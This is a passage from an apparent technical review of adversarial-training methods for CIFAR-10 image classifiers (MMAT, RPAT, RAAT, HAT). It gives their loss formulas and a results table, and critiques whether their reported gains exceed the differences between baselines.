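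The results Zhou and colleagues report are hard to believe. On CIFAR-10, their small network reached 85.4% to 86.1% clean accuracy and about 71% robust accuracy against a ten-step attack at 8/255. The most robust TRADES network in the same comparison reached 50.7% robust accuracy, and Bartoldson and colleagues needed a very large network to reach 73.71% under AutoAttack. In the ablation, adding anti-adversaries while keeping the same radius for every image reduced robust error from 57.6% to 28.7%. Gradient masking is a likely explanation, since GAIRAT also looked unusually robust until researchers attacked it differently. Zhou and colleagues also copied the competing methods' results from an earlier paper, so the tests may have differed.

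### Smaller radii with a less robust teacher

*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* introduces MMAT, which divides correctly classified images into three grades. It first estimates their margins on a network trained at 8/255. The 40% closest to the boundary get a radius of 5/255, the next 30% get 10/255, and the rest get 15/255. To save computation, training assigns the grades by the network's largest class score, with cut-offs at 2 and 6. Misclassified images are not perturbed.

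With p for the network's class probabilities and z for its class scores before they become probabilities, the loss is:

−log p_y(x + δ) − log( 1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x + δ) ) + a · ‖z_teacher(x) − z(x)‖²

The middle term also penalises confidence in the most likely wrong class. The teacher is a network trained with a perturbation budget of 6/255. Setting a = 1/4 worked well. MMAT reached 85.32% clean accuracy and 48.49% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.50% and 47.67% for PGD training.

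Changing the radius for images near the boundary from 3/255 to 7/255 moved both clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD by only about half a point. Moving the lower cut-off from 2 to 4, which assigns the smallest radius to more images, had a larger effect. It produced the usual trade-off, raising clean accuracy to 87.71% and lowering accuracy under PGD from 55.58% to 52.13%.

Much of MMAT's gain in clean accuracy could come from its teacher. LBGAT, which copies a standard network's scores and uses one radius for all images, reached 85.28% clean accuracy in the same comparison, nearly matching MMAT. LBGAT was 1.2 points less robust, so MMAT's graded radii and extra loss term may contribute more to robustness than to clean accuracy.

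### Whether robust networks learn their failures better

Wang and Liu question the assumption that adversarial examples succeed because the network has not learned them well enough. They measure perception consistency as the mean squared difference between the network's class scores on a clean image and on its perturbed version, calculated separately for perturbed images the network classifies correctly and those it misclassifies. They take a smaller difference to mean that the network has learned the image better.

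With standard training and random noise, the network's scores changed more on the images it got wrong than on those it got right, but after PGD training, under a 20-step PGD attack, they changed less. The same reversal appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with other architectures. Wang and Liu conclude that training makes the network's scores too constant around the images it gets wrong, while the boundary stays too close to them.

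"Learned better" overstates what the measure shows, because the measure doesn't account for how far the correct class was ahead. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 on one image and by 6 on another. An attack that reduces the first lead by 1.5 succeeds, while one that reduces the second by 3 fails. The scores changed more on the second image, even though the network learned that image better in any ordinary sense.

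Many of the failures probably had small leads or none. A comparable PGD-trained network in the same paper had 82.92% clean accuracy and 50.61% under PGD, so about a third of the images it got wrong under attack were already misclassified when clean. Dong and colleagues split test images into halves by clean loss and found that TRADES's accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 73.6 points lower on the higher-loss half. Repeating Wang and Liu's comparison on correctly classified images with equal leads would show whether the reversal still occurs.

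The finding neither confirms nor refutes the excess-margin account, since a network's margins can be too small in some places and too large in others. But Wang and Liu's explanation conflicts with the one behind HAT. They blame a boundary that stays too close to hard images, while HAT was designed to correct one that moves too far away.

Their proposed mechanism is also uncertain. They argue that when scores are constant, the gradient with respect to the perturbation is too small to guide the boundary. But training moves the boundary through gradients with respect to the weights, and the formula of Xu and colleagues implies that the same increase in the correct class's lead moves the boundary farther where the scores are flatter.

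### Penalising uneven change

Wang and Liu's remedy, Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT), adds a penalty to the usual adversarial loss. For a point a fraction α of the way to the adversarial image, the loss is:

L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · MSE( [z(x + αδ) − z(x)] / α , [z(x + δ) − z(x + αδ)] / (1 − α) )

MSE is the mean squared difference, and the standard settings are λ = 1 and α = 0.5. With α = 0.5, the penalty is 16 times the MSE between the scores at the midpoint and the average of the scores at the two ends. It is zero when the scores change at a steady rate.

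The penalty is also zero when the scores do not change at all, although Wang and Liu present RPAT as an alternative to requiring constant scores. The first term still trains the network to give the original label at the full radius. In effect, RPAT discourages sudden changes between the clean image and the adversarial one. Whether clean or adversarial accuracy benefits more depends on the dataset. Adding RPAT to PGD training on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.20% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 48.00%. On CIFAR-100, it raised clean accuracy from 56.56% to 58.22%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 25.02% to 24.88%. Adding it to MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified images, lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.5 points.

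RPAT++ adds the penalty to ReBAT. At the ordinary training radius, it reached 82.63% clean accuracy and 51.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. Raising the radius to 10/255 late in training lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points, to 79.25%, and raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.25 points, to 51.25%.

The Robust Alignment method of Wang and colleagues, RAAT, combines a perturbation of 0.8/255 for boundary images with a penalty on two augmented versions of each image, x₁ and x₂. With δ₁ and δ₂ for their adversarial perturbations, μ for a blending weight between 0 and 1, and ℓ for a measure of difference such as squared error, the penalty is:

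ℓ( f( μ(x₁ + δ₁) + (1 − μ)(x₂ + δ₂) ), μ f(x₁) + (1 − μ) f(x₂) )

RAAT clearly relaxes the demand only by using a smaller perturbation for images near the boundary. It also adds a penalty that trains the network to classify a blend of two attacked images as the same blend of its predictions for the clean images. Wang and colleagues say that a network's internal representation should change along with the perturbation as long as the label stays the same, but the penalty's target contains only clean predictions. At μ = 1 it becomes a penalty of the kind TRADES uses, which opposes any change under attack. Their theorem about the penalty assumes a budget close to zero, so it offers little support at 8/255.

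### Gains compared with differences between baselines

The table lists CIFAR-10 results at a perturbation budget of 8/255 for 18-layer residual networks and their pre-activation variant. Each row gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, with a baseline from the same paper. RAAT# is RAAT built on ReBAT.

| Method | Baseline | Baseline result | Method's result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
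| Boundary points | Temporal ensembling | 82.11 / 49.99 | 83.99 / 50.17 | +1.88 / +0.18 |
| Boundary points, perturbed weights | Same without boundary points | 81.06 / 50.67 | 83.71 / 50.38 | +2.65 / −0.29 |
| UIAT | PGD | 83.80 / 47.68 | 85.01 / 49.11 | +1.21 / +1.43 |
| MMAT | PGD | 83.50 / 47.67 | 85.32 / 48.49 | +1.82 / +0.82 |
| RPAT | PGD | 82.92 / 46.74 | 83.20 / 48.00 | +0.28 / +1.26 |
| RAAT | PGD | 82.92 / 46.74 | 83.69 / 47.94 | +0.77 / +1.20 |
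| RPAT++ | ReBAT | 82.09 / 50.72 | 82.63 / 51.00 | +0.54 / +0.28 |
| RAAT# | ReBAT | 82.09 / 50.72 | 82.76 / 51.65 | +0.67 / +0.93 |

Including Hameed and Buesser's, with 82.03% clean accuracy and 48.04% under AutoAttack, the PGD baselines differ by up to 1.8 points in clean accuracy and 1.3 under AutoAttack. Boundary points with temporal ensembling is the only method whose gains over its own PGD baseline exceed both differences, at 2.0 points in clean accuracy and 2.1 under AutoAttack. MMAT's gain in clean accuracy and UIAT's gain in robustness barely exceed the corresponding differences, while RPAT's and RAAT's gains are within them on both measures. Dong and colleagues' PGD baseline has slightly higher clean accuracy than RAAT and is only 0.3 points less robust.

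Gains smaller than these differences can still be real, because each paper trains its baseline and its method under similar conditions. RAAT's gain of 0.77 points is about three times the standard deviation across runs. But a developer could gain as much by changing ordinary training settings. In Wang and Liu's comparison, for example, PGD training with weight averaging reached 83.50% and 49.89%, and its clean accuracy was higher than that of either method built on ReBAT.

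The advantage of RPAT++ over ReBAT is especially fragile. The Robust Alignment paper, which Wang and Liu co-authored, compares methods on the same architecture and lists RPAT at 82.27% and 50.75%, only 0.18 and 0.03 points above ReBAT.

HAT's results vary when different groups repeat the method. Across four sets of published results for the 18-layer network, HAT's clean accuracy ranges from 83.05% to 85.95% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.28% to 49.60%. If results for the newer methods vary as much between groups, their order in the table could easily change.
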